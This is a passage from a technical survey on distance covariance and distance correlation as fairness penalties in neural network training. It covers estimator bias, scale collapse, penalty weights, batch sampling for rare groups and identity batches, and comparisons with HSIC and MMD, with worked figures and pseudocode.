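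dCor² divides by the distance variances, so if everyone in the batch belongs to one group, the distance variance of Z is zero and the formula becomes 0/0. Zhen and colleagues follow the convention of setting dCor² to zero in this case, which in code means leaving out the penalty for that batch. The dCov² loss needs no such rule because every entry of B is then zero, which makes the gradient zero.

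The distance variance of R can also be close to zero. Adding a constant ε to the denominator avoids division by zero, but the choice of ε matters. *A Unified Framework for Tabular Generative Modeling* (2024) adds such a constant in a loss based on ordinary correlations and proves a gradient bound proportional to 1/ε, so a smaller ε allows larger gradients.

### dCov² or dCor² as the loss

As noted earlier, an encoder can lower dCov² simply by shrinking its vectors. Gradient descent does this automatically, because dCov² is proportional to their scale, which implies that

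$$\sum_k\langle R_k,\nabla_{R_k}\mathrm{dCov}^2\rangle=\mathrm{dCov}^2$$

A small gradient step of size η on the penalty changes the sum of squared lengths, $\sum_k|R_k|^2$, by about −2ηλ dCov². The vectors shrink whenever the estimate is positive, and the biased estimate stays positive even under independence. The unbiased estimate is negative on some batches, which expands the vectors again, and under independence the two effects cancel on average.

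The loss dCor² removes the incentive to shrink. Its gradient for one vector, using the biased estimates, is

$$\nabla_{R_k}\mathrm{dCor}^2=\frac{2}{n^2\sqrt{V_RV_Z}}\sum_{j\ne k}\Big(B_{kj}-\frac{C}{V_R}A_{kj}\Big)u_{kj}$$

where C is dCov², and $V_R$ and $V_Z$ are the distance variances. The fraction $C/V_R$ is the slope of a least-squares line that predicts the entries of B from those of A, so the bracket contains what is left of the attribute distances after this prediction. The left side of the previous identity becomes zero, which means that a small step leaves the overall size of the vectors unchanged.

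As a result, the gradient of dCor² can vanish even when dCor² is 1. This happens if R is an exact copy of gender, because A then predicts B perfectly and every bracket is zero. Training would rarely stay at such a point, since the slightest other variation in R moves it away, but the gradient of dCov² does not vanish there.

The more serious weakness of dCor² appears when the vectors are nearly constant. Shrinking them tenfold leaves dCor² the same but makes its gradient ten times larger. The loss also jumps when the vectors become constant. A coordinate that is 0 for men and 0.000001 for women has a dCor² of 1, while one that is 0 for everyone has a dCor² of 0 by convention. An encoder whose output collapses, perhaps because λ is too large, can therefore receive very large and erratic gradients.

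Kasieczka and Shih chose dCor² because it decorrelates equally strongly at any scale. They trained with batches of 2,048 jets and report that this large size helped numerical stability. At that size, they found no practical benefit from using the unbiased estimator.

Most users can't raise the batch size that far. *B2P-Corr* (2026), which studies the bias of mini-batch gradients for Pearson and concordance correlation, tracks the averages in the formula across batches instead of recomputing them from each batch. The same idea would suit dCor², where a program could keep running averages of C, $V_R$ and $V_Z$, use them for the coefficients in the gradient, and take only the directions from the current batch. The averages would lag behind as the encoder changes, but a single batch with a small denominator could no longer dominate training.

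Keeping the distance variance of R above a minimum would prevent the encoder from shrinking its vectors towards zero. The upper limit that Zhen and colleagues place on the distance variances in their convergence argument does not prevent this, because an encoder that shrinks its vectors easily satisfies it.

Penalising dCov² requires some other control of scale. Shi and colleagues clip each coordinate to between −10 and 10, which stops the vectors from growing without limit but not from shrinking. Clipping also makes the gradient zero for any coordinate outside the range, so that coordinate can return only if updates for other people or coordinates happen to bring it back.

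The spread of the vectors has to stay fixed, and standardising each coordinate over the batch to mean 0 and variance 1 achieves this. Scaling every vector to length 1 isn't sufficient, because the vectors can still crowd around one point on the sphere, with tiny differences that the head magnifies. Standardising also stops an encoder from hiding gender in one very small coordinate next to large ones, though not from hiding it in a small combination of several coordinates. However, it makes each person's vector depend on who else is in the batch, so the gradient is no longer exactly right on average.

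The problem is milder for a penalty on predicted probabilities. No later layer can magnify the differences between them, so shrinking those differences directly worsens the prediction loss.

### How four methods build the objective

Guo and colleagues came to distance correlation from graph regularisation, a technique that gives similar vectors to items joined by an edge. It adds to the loss

$$\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}\,|R_i-R_j|^2$$

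where $W_{ij}$ is the weight of the edge between i and j. *DISCOMAX* (2013) and Vepakomma, Tonde and Elgammal show how this is related to distance covariance. If the centred attribute distances $B_{ij}$ serve as edge weights, the sum equals n² times the biased dCov² with squared distances. The graph then joins people from different groups by positive edges, which attract, and people from the same group by negative edges, which repel. (Both papers wanted the opposite of fairness methods, since they maximised dependence on a label.)

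With squared distances, however, the penalty depends only on the group means, so it moves the two groups towards each other without changing their shapes. Ordinary distances give edge weights of $B_{ij}/|R_i-R_j|$, which a program has to recompute at every step. The gradient written with these weights is the same as the one derived above.

Huang and Liu describe the method of Guo and colleagues as using a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each input into a random vector and learns to reconstruct the input from it. Zhou and colleagues add that the method's objective combines reconstruction, prediction and fairness. Reconstruction works against the penalty, because a vector that retains enough information to recover the whole input also contains whatever the input reveals about gender.

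Huang and Liu drop the reconstruction and start from a constrained problem, which is to minimise the prediction loss subject to zero distance covariance between the predictions and Z. The standard way to handle such a constraint is the Lagrangian,

$$\mathcal L(\theta,\lambda)=\text{prediction loss}+\lambda\,\mathrm{dCov}^2_V(\hat Y,Z)$$

where θ stands for the network's parameters and the predictions $\hat Y$ are the network's scores. This looks the same as the usual penalised loss, but λ is now a variable that training adjusts. Huang and Liu's image classifier consists of a standard 18-layer encoder and a small head with 128 hidden units, and the penalty requires no change to either.

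Shi and colleagues penalise the representation within each class and also reward its dependence on the label. Their experimental loss is

$$\alpha\big[\text{prediction loss}-\mathrm{dCov}^2(Y,R)\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{dCov}^2(R,Z\mid Y)$$

with one-hot labels and a number α between 0 and 1. For the biographies, a language model, which they leave unchanged, first turns each text into 768 numbers. The trainable encoder maps these to 768 new numbers through three blocks of densely connected layers, and the head is a single linear layer.

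Stretching all vectors by 1% increases both distance covariances by 1%, so the encoder can reduce the combined loss from the reward and penalty by lengthening its vectors whenever α times the reward exceeds (1 − α) times the penalty. Within these two terms, only the clipping limits this growth. If 28 equally common occupations sat at random corners of the clipped space, the reward would be about 19, whereas guessing evenly among them gives a prediction loss of only 3.3. The reward may not be necessary, though, since removing it changed the results on the biographies only slightly.

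Zhou and colleagues go further and train the encoder without any head. Their loss is

$$-\alpha\,\mathrm{dCov}^2(R,Y)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{dCov}^2(R,Z)+\gamma\,\mathcal E(R,N)$$

where $\mathcal E(R,N)$ is the energy distance between the representation and a sample from a standard normal distribution. Once the encoder is finished, they freeze it and train a classifier on its output with the ordinary prediction loss. The same encoder can thus serve several kinds of classifier, but no classifier ever tells it which of its errors matter.

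Zhou and colleagues' argument requires a measure of dependence that no transformation of a variable can increase, but doubling the vectors doubles dCov². They therefore restrict R to a standard normal distribution, which fixes its scale. In their experiments with simulated and tabular data, however, the weight on this restriction, γ, is only 0.001, which seems too weak to enforce it. With eight coordinates, the energy distance grows by at most 1.6 when the scale grows by 1, which adds 0.0016 to the loss. If the label is the sign of one of the eight coordinates, dCov²(R, Y) is about 0.08 at scale 1, so with α = 0.5 the same growth in scale makes this term lower the loss by a further 0.04. Unless the fairness penalty nearly cancels this reduction, the vectors can keep growing. The accompanying theory avoids the problem by assuming that the network's output is bounded.

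### Setting the penalty weight

Most researchers train with several values of λ and compare the results. The ranges differ widely:

| Method | Quantity penalised | Range of λ |
|---|---|---|
| Kasieczka and Shih | dCor² of the output | 0 to 600 |
| Huang and Liu | biased dCov² of the predictions | starting values from 0.5 to 20 |
| Shi and colleagues | unbiased dCov² of the representation, within classes | 0.11 to 9 |
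| Zhou and colleagues | unbiased dCov² of the representation | 0 to 99 |

For both Shi and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues, λ is (1 − α)/α. The loss used by Zhou and colleagues contains no prediction error, so their λ is the weight relative to the label reward.

These weights can't be carried over from one method to another. dCor² never exceeds 1 and is close to 0 for most of training, so even a weight of 600 adds only 0.6 to the loss when dCor² is 0.001. dCov² between a clipped vector with 768 coordinates and a binary attribute can in principle reach 139. Recoding the attribute, standardising the vectors or changing their length also changes how strong the dCov² penalty is at a given λ.

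To choose α, Shi and colleagues test values from 0.1 to 0.9. Of the encoders that keep at least 95% of the unpenalised model's accuracy on validation data, they choose the one with the smallest average of two fairness gaps. If none qualifies, they take the most accurate. The selected values correspond to a λ of 0.43 for the biographies, 1 for the celebrity photographs and 9 for the bank customers. The 95% threshold is a judgement about how much accuracy to give up for fairness, though it is easier to explain to an outsider than a value of λ.

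Huang and Liu's rule for raising λ after each pass through the data is known as dual ascent. The derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to λ is simply dCov², so the update is

$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\beta\,\overline{\mathrm{dCov}^2_V}$$

where the bar denotes the average over the batches and β is a step size. The weight rises quickly while the predictions depend strongly on the attribute and slowly later on.

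Dual ascent still requires the user to choose a weight. If the average estimate is 0.01, forty passes raise λ by only 0.4β, so the final weight stays near the starting value unless β is large. Huang and Liu trace the trade-off between accuracy and fairness by varying that starting value. The biased estimate also cannot reach the target of exactly zero. A more useful constraint would use the unbiased estimate and allow a small tolerance τ, with the update λ ← max(0, λ + β(dCov² − τ)). The weight could then fall again once dependence was below τ, and the user would choose an acceptable level of dependence instead of a weight.

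### One training step

The following pseudocode performs one step with the unbiased estimator, a marginal penalty on the representation and standardised coordinates:

```
given: X, Y, Z for n >= 4 people, penalty weight lam, eps = 1e-12

# forward pass
R = encoder(X)
R = (R - mean(R)) / sqrt(var(R) + 1e-5)    # per coordinate, over the batch
prediction_loss = mean(cross_entropy(head(R), Y))

# attribute distances: constants, no gradient
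b[i,j] = |Z[i] - Z[j]|
r[i]   = sum over j of b[i,j]
t      = sum over i of r[i]
B[i,j] = b[i,j] - (r[i] + r[j])/(n-2) + t/((n-1)*(n-2))
B[i,i] = 0

# representation distances: these carry the gradient
a[i,j] = sqrt(|R[i] - R[j]|^2 + eps)
penalty = sum(a * B) / (n*(n-3))           # keep the sign if negative

# backward pass
loss = prediction_loss + lam * penalty
update encoder and head with the gradient of loss
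```

For the reason given above, the square root needs ε even though B is zero on the diagonal. The head must receive the same standardised vectors as the penalty. After training, fixed averages from the training data replace the batch mean and variance, so a person's vector no longer depends on the rest of the batch. For a conditional penalty, the program repeats the two distance blocks within each class that has at least four people in the batch and combines the results using the chosen class weights.

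## Batches with few classes or few members of a group

A randomly drawn mini-batch may contain nobody from a rare group, or too few people from some classes to compare the groups within them. The penalty is then zero, however strongly the representation depends on the sensitive attribute. Batches for face and speaker recognition contain several samples from each of a few people, which can make the penalty large even when there is almost no dependence in the population.

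### When a group is missing

If 5% of the population belongs to the smaller group, a batch of n people contains none of its members with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is 19% for a batch of 32 and 0.14% for a batch of 128. As noted earlier, dCov² and its gradient are zero for such a batch, and dCor² is 0/0. The batch still trains the network to predict the class, but it provides no information about dependence.

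With the unbiased estimator, one member of the group is not enough either. If k people in the batch belong to one group and m = n − k to the other, the estimator simplifies to

$$\mathrm{dCov}^2_U=\frac{2\,k(k-1)\,m(m-1)}{n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)}\,\big(2\hat a_{10}-\hat a_{11}-\hat a_{00}\big)$$

where each $\hat a$ is the average distance over pairs of different people in the batch. When k = 1, the estimate is zero wherever that person's vector lies, because a single vector contains no information about how spread out its group is. (The biased estimator does give a value here, but only by treating the group as a single point with no spread.) Batches that contribute nothing are therefore much more common than batches with a missing group:

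| Batch size | 5% group: no members | 5% group: fewer than two | 1% group: no members | 1% group: fewer than two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 19% | 52% | 72% | 96% |
| 128 | 0.14% | 1.1% | 28% | 63% |
| 1,024 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 0.003% | 0.04% |

These zeros help make the estimator right on average, since batches with more members than usual compensate for them. For a 5% group, the population factor in front of the energy distance is 0.0045, but in a batch of 32 with four members it is 0.021.

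Skipping single-group batches entirely changes the training objective, whereas leaving out only their dCov² penalty does not, because that penalty is already zero. If a group makes up 5% of the data and batches have 32 examples, the group's average share rises to 6.2% in the batches that contain at least one of its members, so its prediction errors count for more. The average penalty also rises by 24% relative to the prediction loss.

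### What experiments with small batches found

Most of the experiments on batch size concern related penalties on predictions. Buyl, Defrance and De Bie (2023), in *fairret*, used a penalty that compares each group's rate of positive predictions with the overall rate. They divided an unfair income classifier's 39,133 test cases into batches and averaged the penalty over them. Small batches overestimated the penalty for the whole test set, and the average came close to that value only from a batch size of about 1,024. They call the loss "mostly meaningless" at very small sizes, since whole groups are missing from the batches. They trained with batches of 4,096 to be safe.

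*Metrizing Fairness* (2022) is closer to distance covariance because it penalises the energy distance between two groups' predictions. It compares a biased and an unbiased estimator of this distance. On a drug dataset with 1,413 training samples, batch size greatly affected the results of the biased version but hardly affected those of the unbiased one. In a simulated regression with batches of four, the biased version stopped improving after about 500 samples. With batches of 50, it improved more slowly at first but was still improving after 4,000 samples. The unbiased version did well even with batches of four.

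Two papers on a different dependence penalty suggest that small batches are tolerable if the gradient is unbiased, meaning right on average. In *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization* (2021), training with batches of four achieved almost the same trade-off between fairness and accuracy as training on all the data, while none of the rival penalties beat a naive baseline at a batch size of one. *Dr. FERMI* (2023) reports stable results with batches of two and eight, and attributes them to an unbiased gradient. However, all these experiments penalised predictions, and estimates are noisier for a representation with hundreds of coordinates.

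In other tests, batch size made little difference. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) tried sizes from 32 to 1,024 on seven datasets and found small, inconsistent effects on fairness. Yamada, Konishi and Kawahara (2026), in *Predictive Fair Representation Learning with Variational Autoencoders*, extended the method of Liu and colleagues and found fairly stable results for sizes from 32 to 256. But the smaller group made up at least 19% of each of their four datasets. At 19%, only about one batch of 32 in 850 would lack the group, so the experiment is weak evidence about rare groups.

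The method in *Metrizing Fairness* makes every batch usable by adding people until each group has at least two members. For a 5% group and a target size of 32, about half of the batches would need extra people, and the average batch size would be 46. An extended batch always ends with a member of the scarce group, which would give that group too much influence on the prediction loss. To correct for this, the method weights each person's loss. In an extended batch of N people, each of the two scarce members has weight N/(2(N − 1)), or about one half, and everyone else has weight N/(N − 1).

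### Classes that are too small or contain one group

A conditional penalty compares the groups within each class, so it needs enough people in every class. The estimator used by Shi and colleagues leaves out any class with fewer than four people in the batch. They used batches of 128 for most datasets but 256 for the biographies, to include more of the 28 occupations. For an occupation with 1% of the biographies, the larger size raises the chance of having at least four people in a batch from 4% to 25%.

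The class weights count subsets of four people, so leaving out classes with fewer than four is consistent with them. Leaving out small classes matters more if the designer wants equal weights. Suppose the program gives every occupation a fixed weight of 1/28 and adds zero when an occupation has fewer than four people in the batch. The 1% occupation then gets, on average, only a quarter of its intended influence. Dividing its estimate by 0.25, the chance that the program includes it, would restore the right average but make the gradient noisier.

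A class with four or more people can still contribute nothing to the average. In the earlier example, a batch has 13 surgeons, of whom 14.6% are women on average, so it has a 41% chance of including fewer than two women surgeons. When that happens, the estimate for surgeons is zero, but the class keeps its weight in the average. Dropping such classes and dividing by the remaining weight would give surgeons too much influence, because the average of their nonzero estimates is about 1.7 times their true dCov².

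If an occupation has no women in the entire training set, larger batches can't help. The dCov² for that occupation is zero for every encoder, so the penalty doesn't constrain how the encoder represents women in that occupation. Shi and colleagues exclude this case from their guarantees by assuming that every class contains both groups.

In face recognition, each class is one person, called an identity, and all photographs of that person normally have the same gender label. A conditional penalty is therefore always zero. That leaves the marginal penalty, which cannot reach exactly zero if the vectors identify people perfectly, because identity determines gender.

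### Many samples of a few people

Recognition networks learn to place samples of the same person close together and samples of different people far apart, so their batches need several samples per person. *An end-to-end approach for the verification problem* (2020) describes a typical design for a dataset of 5,994 speakers, where each batch contains five recordings from each of 24 speakers. Öztürk and colleagues similarly train on face vectors, with the same number of identities from each group.

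Neither design was meant for distance correlation, and a simple example shows why combining them would cause trouble. Suppose that a batch contains P identities, half of them women, with K samples each. Suppose also that the network recognises people perfectly, so that all samples of one person have the same vector and any two people's vectors are a distance of 1 apart. The arrangement of the vectors then does not distinguish women from men.

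For the biased estimator, K identical copies of each person are equivalent to one copy. The result for equidistant points therefore applies with P in place of n:

$$\mathrm{dCor}^2_V=\frac{1}{\sqrt{P-1}}$$

This is 1 for two identities and 0.38 for eight, however many samples each of them has. The unbiased estimator doesn't solve the problem. With n = PK, the average distance between a woman's and a man's vector is 1, but the average within a group is lower, because a share (K − 1)/(n/2 − 1) of the pairs consists of two samples of the same person. Putting these averages into the formula for two groups gives

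$$\mathrm{dCov}^2_U=\frac{n(K-1)}{2(n-1)(n-3)}$$

which is zero only when K = 1. For batches of 64, the four estimates are:

| Identities × samples | Biased dCov² | Unbiased dCov² | Biased dCor² | Unbiased dCor² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 32 | 0.250 | 0.258 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 × 8 | 0.063 | 0.058 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 16 × 4 | 0.031 | 0.025 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| 32 × 2 | 0.016 | 0.008 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| 64 × 1 | 0.008 | 0 | 0.13 | 0/0 |

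The unbiased estimator is correct on average only for independently drawn samples. In a random batch from thousands of identities, two samples would almost never show the same person. In the 8 × 8 batch, 11% of pairs do, and the two samples in each of these pairs are close together in R and have the same gender. These pairs inflate the estimated dependence, much as comparing each sample with itself inflates the biased estimate.

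The penalty then works directly against recognition. If samples of the same person are a distance w apart on average, and samples of different people a distance b apart, both within and between the groups, the unbiased estimate becomes

$$\mathrm{dCov}^2_U=\frac{n(K-1)}{2(n-1)(n-3)}\,(b-w)$$

The encoder can lower it by moving different people closer together or by spreading out each person's samples, both of which make people harder to tell apart.

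### Sampling artefact or real dependence

The same value can be an artefact in one task and correct in another. If a door lock has to recognise only eight employees, four women and four men, those eight people are the whole population. Under the same assumptions, the true dCov² is 1/(2P) = 0.063 and the true dCor² is 0.38. Identifying an employee from their vector also reveals their gender, so this dependence is real and changing the batches will not remove it.

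In the speaker dataset, almost all of the estimated dCov² would be an artefact of having few speakers in each batch. If the 5,994 speakers were equidistant and half of them were women, the true dCov² would be 0.00008. For a batch of 24 speakers with five recordings each, the unbiased estimator gives 0.017, about 200 times as much.

The earlier check, shuffling the sensitive attribute within the batch, is misleading here. Shuffling gender among individual samples can give different genders to samples of the same person. The average unbiased estimate then drops to zero, which makes the original value look like genuine dependence. The program should instead shuffle gender among identities, keeping each person's samples together. In the equidistant example, the estimate stays at 0.058 after this shuffle, so it comes from the separation between people rather than from differences in how women's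 and men's vectors are arranged. Whether that separation is real dependence or an artefact depends on how many identities the task has.

### What happens when the penalty attacks the classes

*Protecting Split Learning by Potential Energy Loss* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who obtains the first part of a divided network and tries to recover the class labels from the vectors it produces. The attacker either trains a new head on a few labelled samples or clusters the vectors. One defence is to penalise class separation, measured as the distance correlation between the vectors and the labels.

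Zheng and colleagues argue that this penalty acts much like reducing the distances between classes. Their derivation sets the centred label distance to zero for two samples of the same class, but double centring makes it negative. With ten equally common classes whose labels are 1 apart, it is −0.9 for samples of the same class and 0.1 for samples of different classes. Writing b for the mean distance between classes and w for the mean distance within them, the population value is

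$$\mathrm{dCov}^2(R,Y)=0.09\,(b-w)$$

The penalty therefore also pushes samples of the same class apart, which strengthens their conclusion that it works against class separation. If each of the ten classes belonged wholly to one of two groups of equal size, and the classes were all equally far apart, the dCov² between R and the group would be 0.05(b − w). Penalising dependence on the group would then be the same as penalising dependence on the class, apart from a constant factor.

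The researchers tested the defence on three image datasets and one text dataset, with penalty weights from 1 to 32. It made the attacks less accurate, but usually reduced accuracy on the original task too. On some datasets, the weight seemed to have no effect until it was large, and then training could diverge. On handwritten digits, many pairs of samples from the same class still pointed in almost the same direction. In a two-dimensional plot, the penalty seemed to have split classes into several clusters instead of mixing them. The researchers' own loss, which makes samples of the same class repel each other more strongly at short distances, protected the labels better at the same accuracy.

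These experiments suggest that an identity batch could do erratic damage to a fairness method and that lowering λ may not reliably control it. They don't measure how large the damage would be, because they hid the label and did not involve a sensitive attribute.

### Choosing who goes into a batch

In identity batches, using more people with fewer samples each reduces the artefact. Going from 24 speakers with five recordings each to 60 speakers with two each keeps the batch at 120 recordings and cuts the artefact from 0.017 to 0.004. A loss that compares samples of the same person needs at least two samples per person. *A Speaker Verification Backend with Robust Performance across Conditions* (2021) describes batches with two recordings from each speaker and, in one version, equal numbers of speakers from each training domain. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised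 Contrastive Learning* (2026) builds batches that contain pairs of samples from the same person for every demographic group. Neither paper combines its batches with distance correlation.

A more complete remedy, also based on the formula, is to leave pairs of samples from the same person out of the averages $\hat a_{11}$ and $\hat a_{00}$. In the equidistant example, all three averages are then 1 and the estimated energy distance is zero for any K. If the program draws identities at random within each group, this estimate is right on average for a large population. Each batch must contain at least two identities from each group. The recognition loss can still use the omitted pairs.

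Duplicating members of a rare group to fill a batch recreates the artefact. Suppose a batch of 64 contains 32 different men and eight copies each of four women, with all 36 people equidistant. The unbiased dCov² is 0.029 even though the vectors are arranged without regard to gender. Yamada and colleagues duplicated finished vectors in the data for the classifier trained after the encoder. This improved fairness in eight of twelve comparisons, but it did not test duplication in the penalty's own batches.

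Sampling from each group separately avoids missing groups without duplicating anyone within a batch. For a fixed dataset, *Metrizing Fairness* draws a set number of people from each group, in proportion to its size, and its energy-distance gradient remains unbiased if each group has at least two people in the batch. The paper used this design on several tabular datasets, where it often achieved the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness. With distance covariance, it is simplest to estimate the energy distance directly and multiply it by 2p²q², so that rounding the group sizes doesn't change the strength of the penalty.

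Drawing equal numbers from each group changes the objective. For a 5% group, it makes the dCov² penalty about 28 times stronger for the same energy distance. This is equivalent to raising λ, because each group's distribution of vectors stays the same. But equal sampling also gives the small group half the weight in the prediction loss instead of 5%. *FairBatch* (2020) explains that the gradient from such batches is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of a reweighted loss. Multiplying the prediction losses by 0.1 for the small group and by 1.9 for the large one restores the original weights.

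Sampling by class as well as group can change which representations have a low marginal penalty. In the earlier example, 30% of the women and 60% of the men were surgeons, and a representation that recorded only whether someone was a surgeon had a dCov² of 0.0225. If every batch contained equal numbers of female surgeons, male surgeons, other women and other men, the same representation would have an average penalty of zero, and the encoder would no longer be trained towards demographic parity. A conditional penalty doesn't have this problem, because sampling by class and group leaves the distribution of vectors within each class and group unchanged. The sampling only changes the weight of each class and the strength of the penalty within it.

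### Why gradient accumulation does not replace a large batch

Large batches may not fit in memory because training stores the encoder's intermediate results for every person. The usual solution is gradient accumulation, in which the program processes several small batches, adds up their gradients and then updates the network once. This gives the same gradient for the prediction loss as one large batch, because that loss is an average over individual people, unless the network has layers that use batch averages.

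The penalty is computed from pairs of people, and gradient accumulation leaves out every pair that spans two small batches. Sixteen batches of 32 contain 7,936 pairs, while one batch of 512 contains 130,816. The biased estimator therefore has the same bias as it does with a single batch of 32. The overestimates that Buyl and colleagues found were also averages over small batches, so accumulating those batches would not have corrected them. The identity artefact also remains. Eight accumulated batches, each with eight identities and eight samples per identity, give an average unbiased dCov² of 0.058, whereas one batch with 64 identities and eight samples per identity gives 0.007. With random sampling and the unbiased estimator, accumulation reduces noise, but so does taking more steps with a smaller learning rate.

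A program can compute the gradient of a large batch with little memory by running the encoder twice. The gradient for one person's vector depends on the other vectors only through their values, so the program can encode 512 people in small portions, keep only their vectors, and calculate the penalty's gradient for each vector from all 512. It then encodes each portion again, which takes extra computation, and passes the stored gradients back through the encoder. The resulting gradient is exact if the encoder treats each person separately and produces the same vectors both times.

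A less resource-intensive approximation is to keep vectors from recent batches and include them in the distance matrix as constants. Even if the current batch contains no women, the matrix then includes distances between the batch's men and stored vectors for women. Stored vectors also add identities to a recognition batch. However, they come from earlier versions of the encoder, so distances between old and new vectors partly reflect how the encoder has changed. Öztürk and colleagues store vectors from earlier batches, but only to train the classifier that predicts the attribute. They train the encoder on the current batch alone, so their results don't show whether stored vectors would work in a distance covariance penalty.

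## How it differs from other dependence penalties

Distance covariance is one of several measures that can serve as D in the penalised objective. The alternatives differ in the dependence they detect, in what the designer has to choose besides λ, and in how a program computes them:

| Penalty | Dependence it detects | Choices besides λ | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear correlation | Differences between the groups' average vectors | None | Averages over the batch |
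| Distance covariance | Any kind, but fine detail only weakly | Power of the distance, usually 1 | All pairs in the batch |
| MMD and HSIC | Any kind, with a suitable kernel | Kernel and bandwidth | All pairs in the batch |
| Bounds on mutual information | Any kind, if the bound is tight | The bound and its probability model | Usually a second model |
| Maximal correlation | Any kind | The network that searches for the best function | A second network |
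| Adversary | Whatever the second network can learn | Its size, learning rate and number of steps | Two networks trained against each other |

### Linear correlation

The penalty that takes the least compute is the sum of the squared covariances between Z and each coordinate of R. For two groups with shares p and q, it equals p²q²|μ₁ − μ₀|², where μ₁ and μ₀ are the groups' average vectors. It needs no distance matrix and has no settings, but it is zero whenever the averages are equal, even if the groups differ in other ways, as in the earlier example of a coordinate that is 0 for men and ±1 for women.

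### Distance covariance as a kernel measure

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two groups with a kernel k, which scores how similar two vectors are:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb E\,k(R_1,R_1')+\mathbb E\,k(R_0,R_0')-2\,\mathbb E\,k(R_1,R_0)$$

where the subscript is the person's group. HSIC is the squared MMD between the joint distribution of R and Z and the product of their separate distributions, with one kernel for R and another for Z.

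Statisticians developed distance covariance and machine-learning researchers developed HSIC, and for some years the link between them was unclear. Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2013), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, supplied it by building a kernel from distances. Pick any fixed point r₀ and let

$$k(r,r')=\tfrac12\big(|r-r_0|+|r'-r_0|-|r-r'|\big)$$

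In the formula for MMD², the distances to r₀ cancel, since each group's average distance to r₀ is added once and subtracted once. What remains is $a_{10}-\tfrac12a_{11}-\tfrac12a_{00}$, which is half the energy distance. The same substitution in HSIC replaces each of the two kernels by −½ times a distance, so

$$\mathcal E=2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2,\qquad \mathrm{dCov}^2=4\,\mathrm{HSIC}$$

The constants make no difference in training, because λ absorbs them.

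The equivalence also works in reverse. Every kernel that gives different vectors different feature maps generates a distance, ρ(r, r′) = k(r, r) + k(r′, r′) − 2k(r, r′). For the Gaussian kernel, the usual choice for HSIC, this is

$$\rho(r,r')=2-2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{|r-r'|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

where σ is the bandwidth. HSIC with Gaussian kernels is therefore a distance covariance whose distances level off at 2. With default settings, the two measures still give different results. *The Exact Equivalence of Distance and Kernel Methods for Hypothesis Testing* (2018) points out that Euclidean distance covariance and Gaussian HSIC produce different statistics and different p-values on the same data. It also notes that the fast sorting methods for single numbers work only with Euclidean distance.

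### What remains of the claim that it needs no bandwidth

Euclidean distance has no bandwidth, but choosing it is already a choice of kernel, and it determines which differences between groups count most. Take the earlier pair of examples with nearly the same energy distance: equal means with variances of 1 and 4, and equal variances of 1 with means 0.57 apart. The table gives the energy distance for each, first with Euclidean distance and then with the distance that a Gaussian kernel generates:

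| Distance | Spreads differ | Means differ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.183 | 0.181 | 1.0 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.022 | 1.5 |
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 0.188 | 0.122 | 1.5 |
| Gaussian, σ = 10 | 0.0012 | 0.0063 | 0.2 |

At σ = 10, the Gaussian distance is nearly proportional to the squared distance, so the penalty responds mostly to the means. At σ = 0.1, almost all pairs are nearly the maximum distance apart, and both values are small.

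Euclidean distance has a practical advantage over a Gaussian kernel with a fixed bandwidth σ. If an encoder doubles all its vectors, every Euclidean distance doubles and the ratios between distances stay the same. Under the kernel, doubling the vectors is equivalent to halving σ, so what the penalty measures changes as the encoder trains. The kernel's gradient with respect to distance is largest when two vectors are σ apart and falls to about 5% of that maximum at 3σ, whereas the gradient of Euclidean distance is equally large at every distance. A common remedy is to set σ to the median distance between samples.

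An experiment in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* illustrates how much a bandwidth can matter. It used another Gaussian-kernel penalty, on predicted probabilities of a high income, and kept the penalty weight fixed. Raising σ from 1 to 5 increased the demographic-parity gap from 3.4 to 22.2 points and accuracy from 24.8% to 82.1%. Predicted probabilities are never more than 1 apart, so a kernel with σ = 5 is almost flat and the penalty is roughly twenty times weaker. (The numbers need some caution, since another table in the paper gives an accuracy of 84.7% for a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1.)

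Distance covariance also has a bandwidth-like setting, the power q in |r − r′|^q. Sejdinovic and colleagues found that higher powers were better for detecting a difference in means along one coordinate, and lower powers for fine-grained differences. On densities with a rapid sinusoidal ripple, the test with q = 1/3 made virtually no errors, far fewer than with q = 1. The usual Gaussian kernel clearly beat q = 1 when only the variances differed, but q = 1 did better on two variables with a sinusoidal dependence. They call q = 1 a reasonable heuristic, but not the most powerful choice on either of their independence benchmarks.

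Distance covariance has a good default, with no length scale to adjust during training, but it still makes assumptions about which kinds of dependence matter.

### Long vectors

With hundreds of coordinates, Euclidean distance covariance behaves much more like a linear penalty. *Distance-based and RKHS-based Dependence Metrics in High Dimension* (2019) proves that when both variables are long, the sample distance covariance is approximately a constant times the sum of squared covariances between coordinates. Tests based on it or on HSIC can then detect only linear dependence. Fairness usually involves a long representation and a short attribute. For this case, *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) shows that distance covariance measures only whether the means of the representation's coordinates depend on the attribute.

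With 511 coordinates of independent standard normal noise added to each of the two examples above, the energy distance is 0.010 for the difference in means and 0.0002 for the difference in spreads. The penalty was almost equally sensitive to both before, and is now about fifty times more sensitive to the difference in means. The added coordinates make the distance between vectors large, and over the small range in which one coordinate can change it, a large distance is almost a linear function of its square. The penalty therefore behaves almost as if it used squared distances, which would make it depend only on the difference in means.

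The limit applies to differences confined to a few coordinates. If all 512 coordinates had variance 1 in one group and 4 in the other, the groups' vectors would differ greatly in length and the energy distance would be 5.2. But a network trained to reduce the penalty will remove large differences like this first, and the remaining differences may barely affect it.

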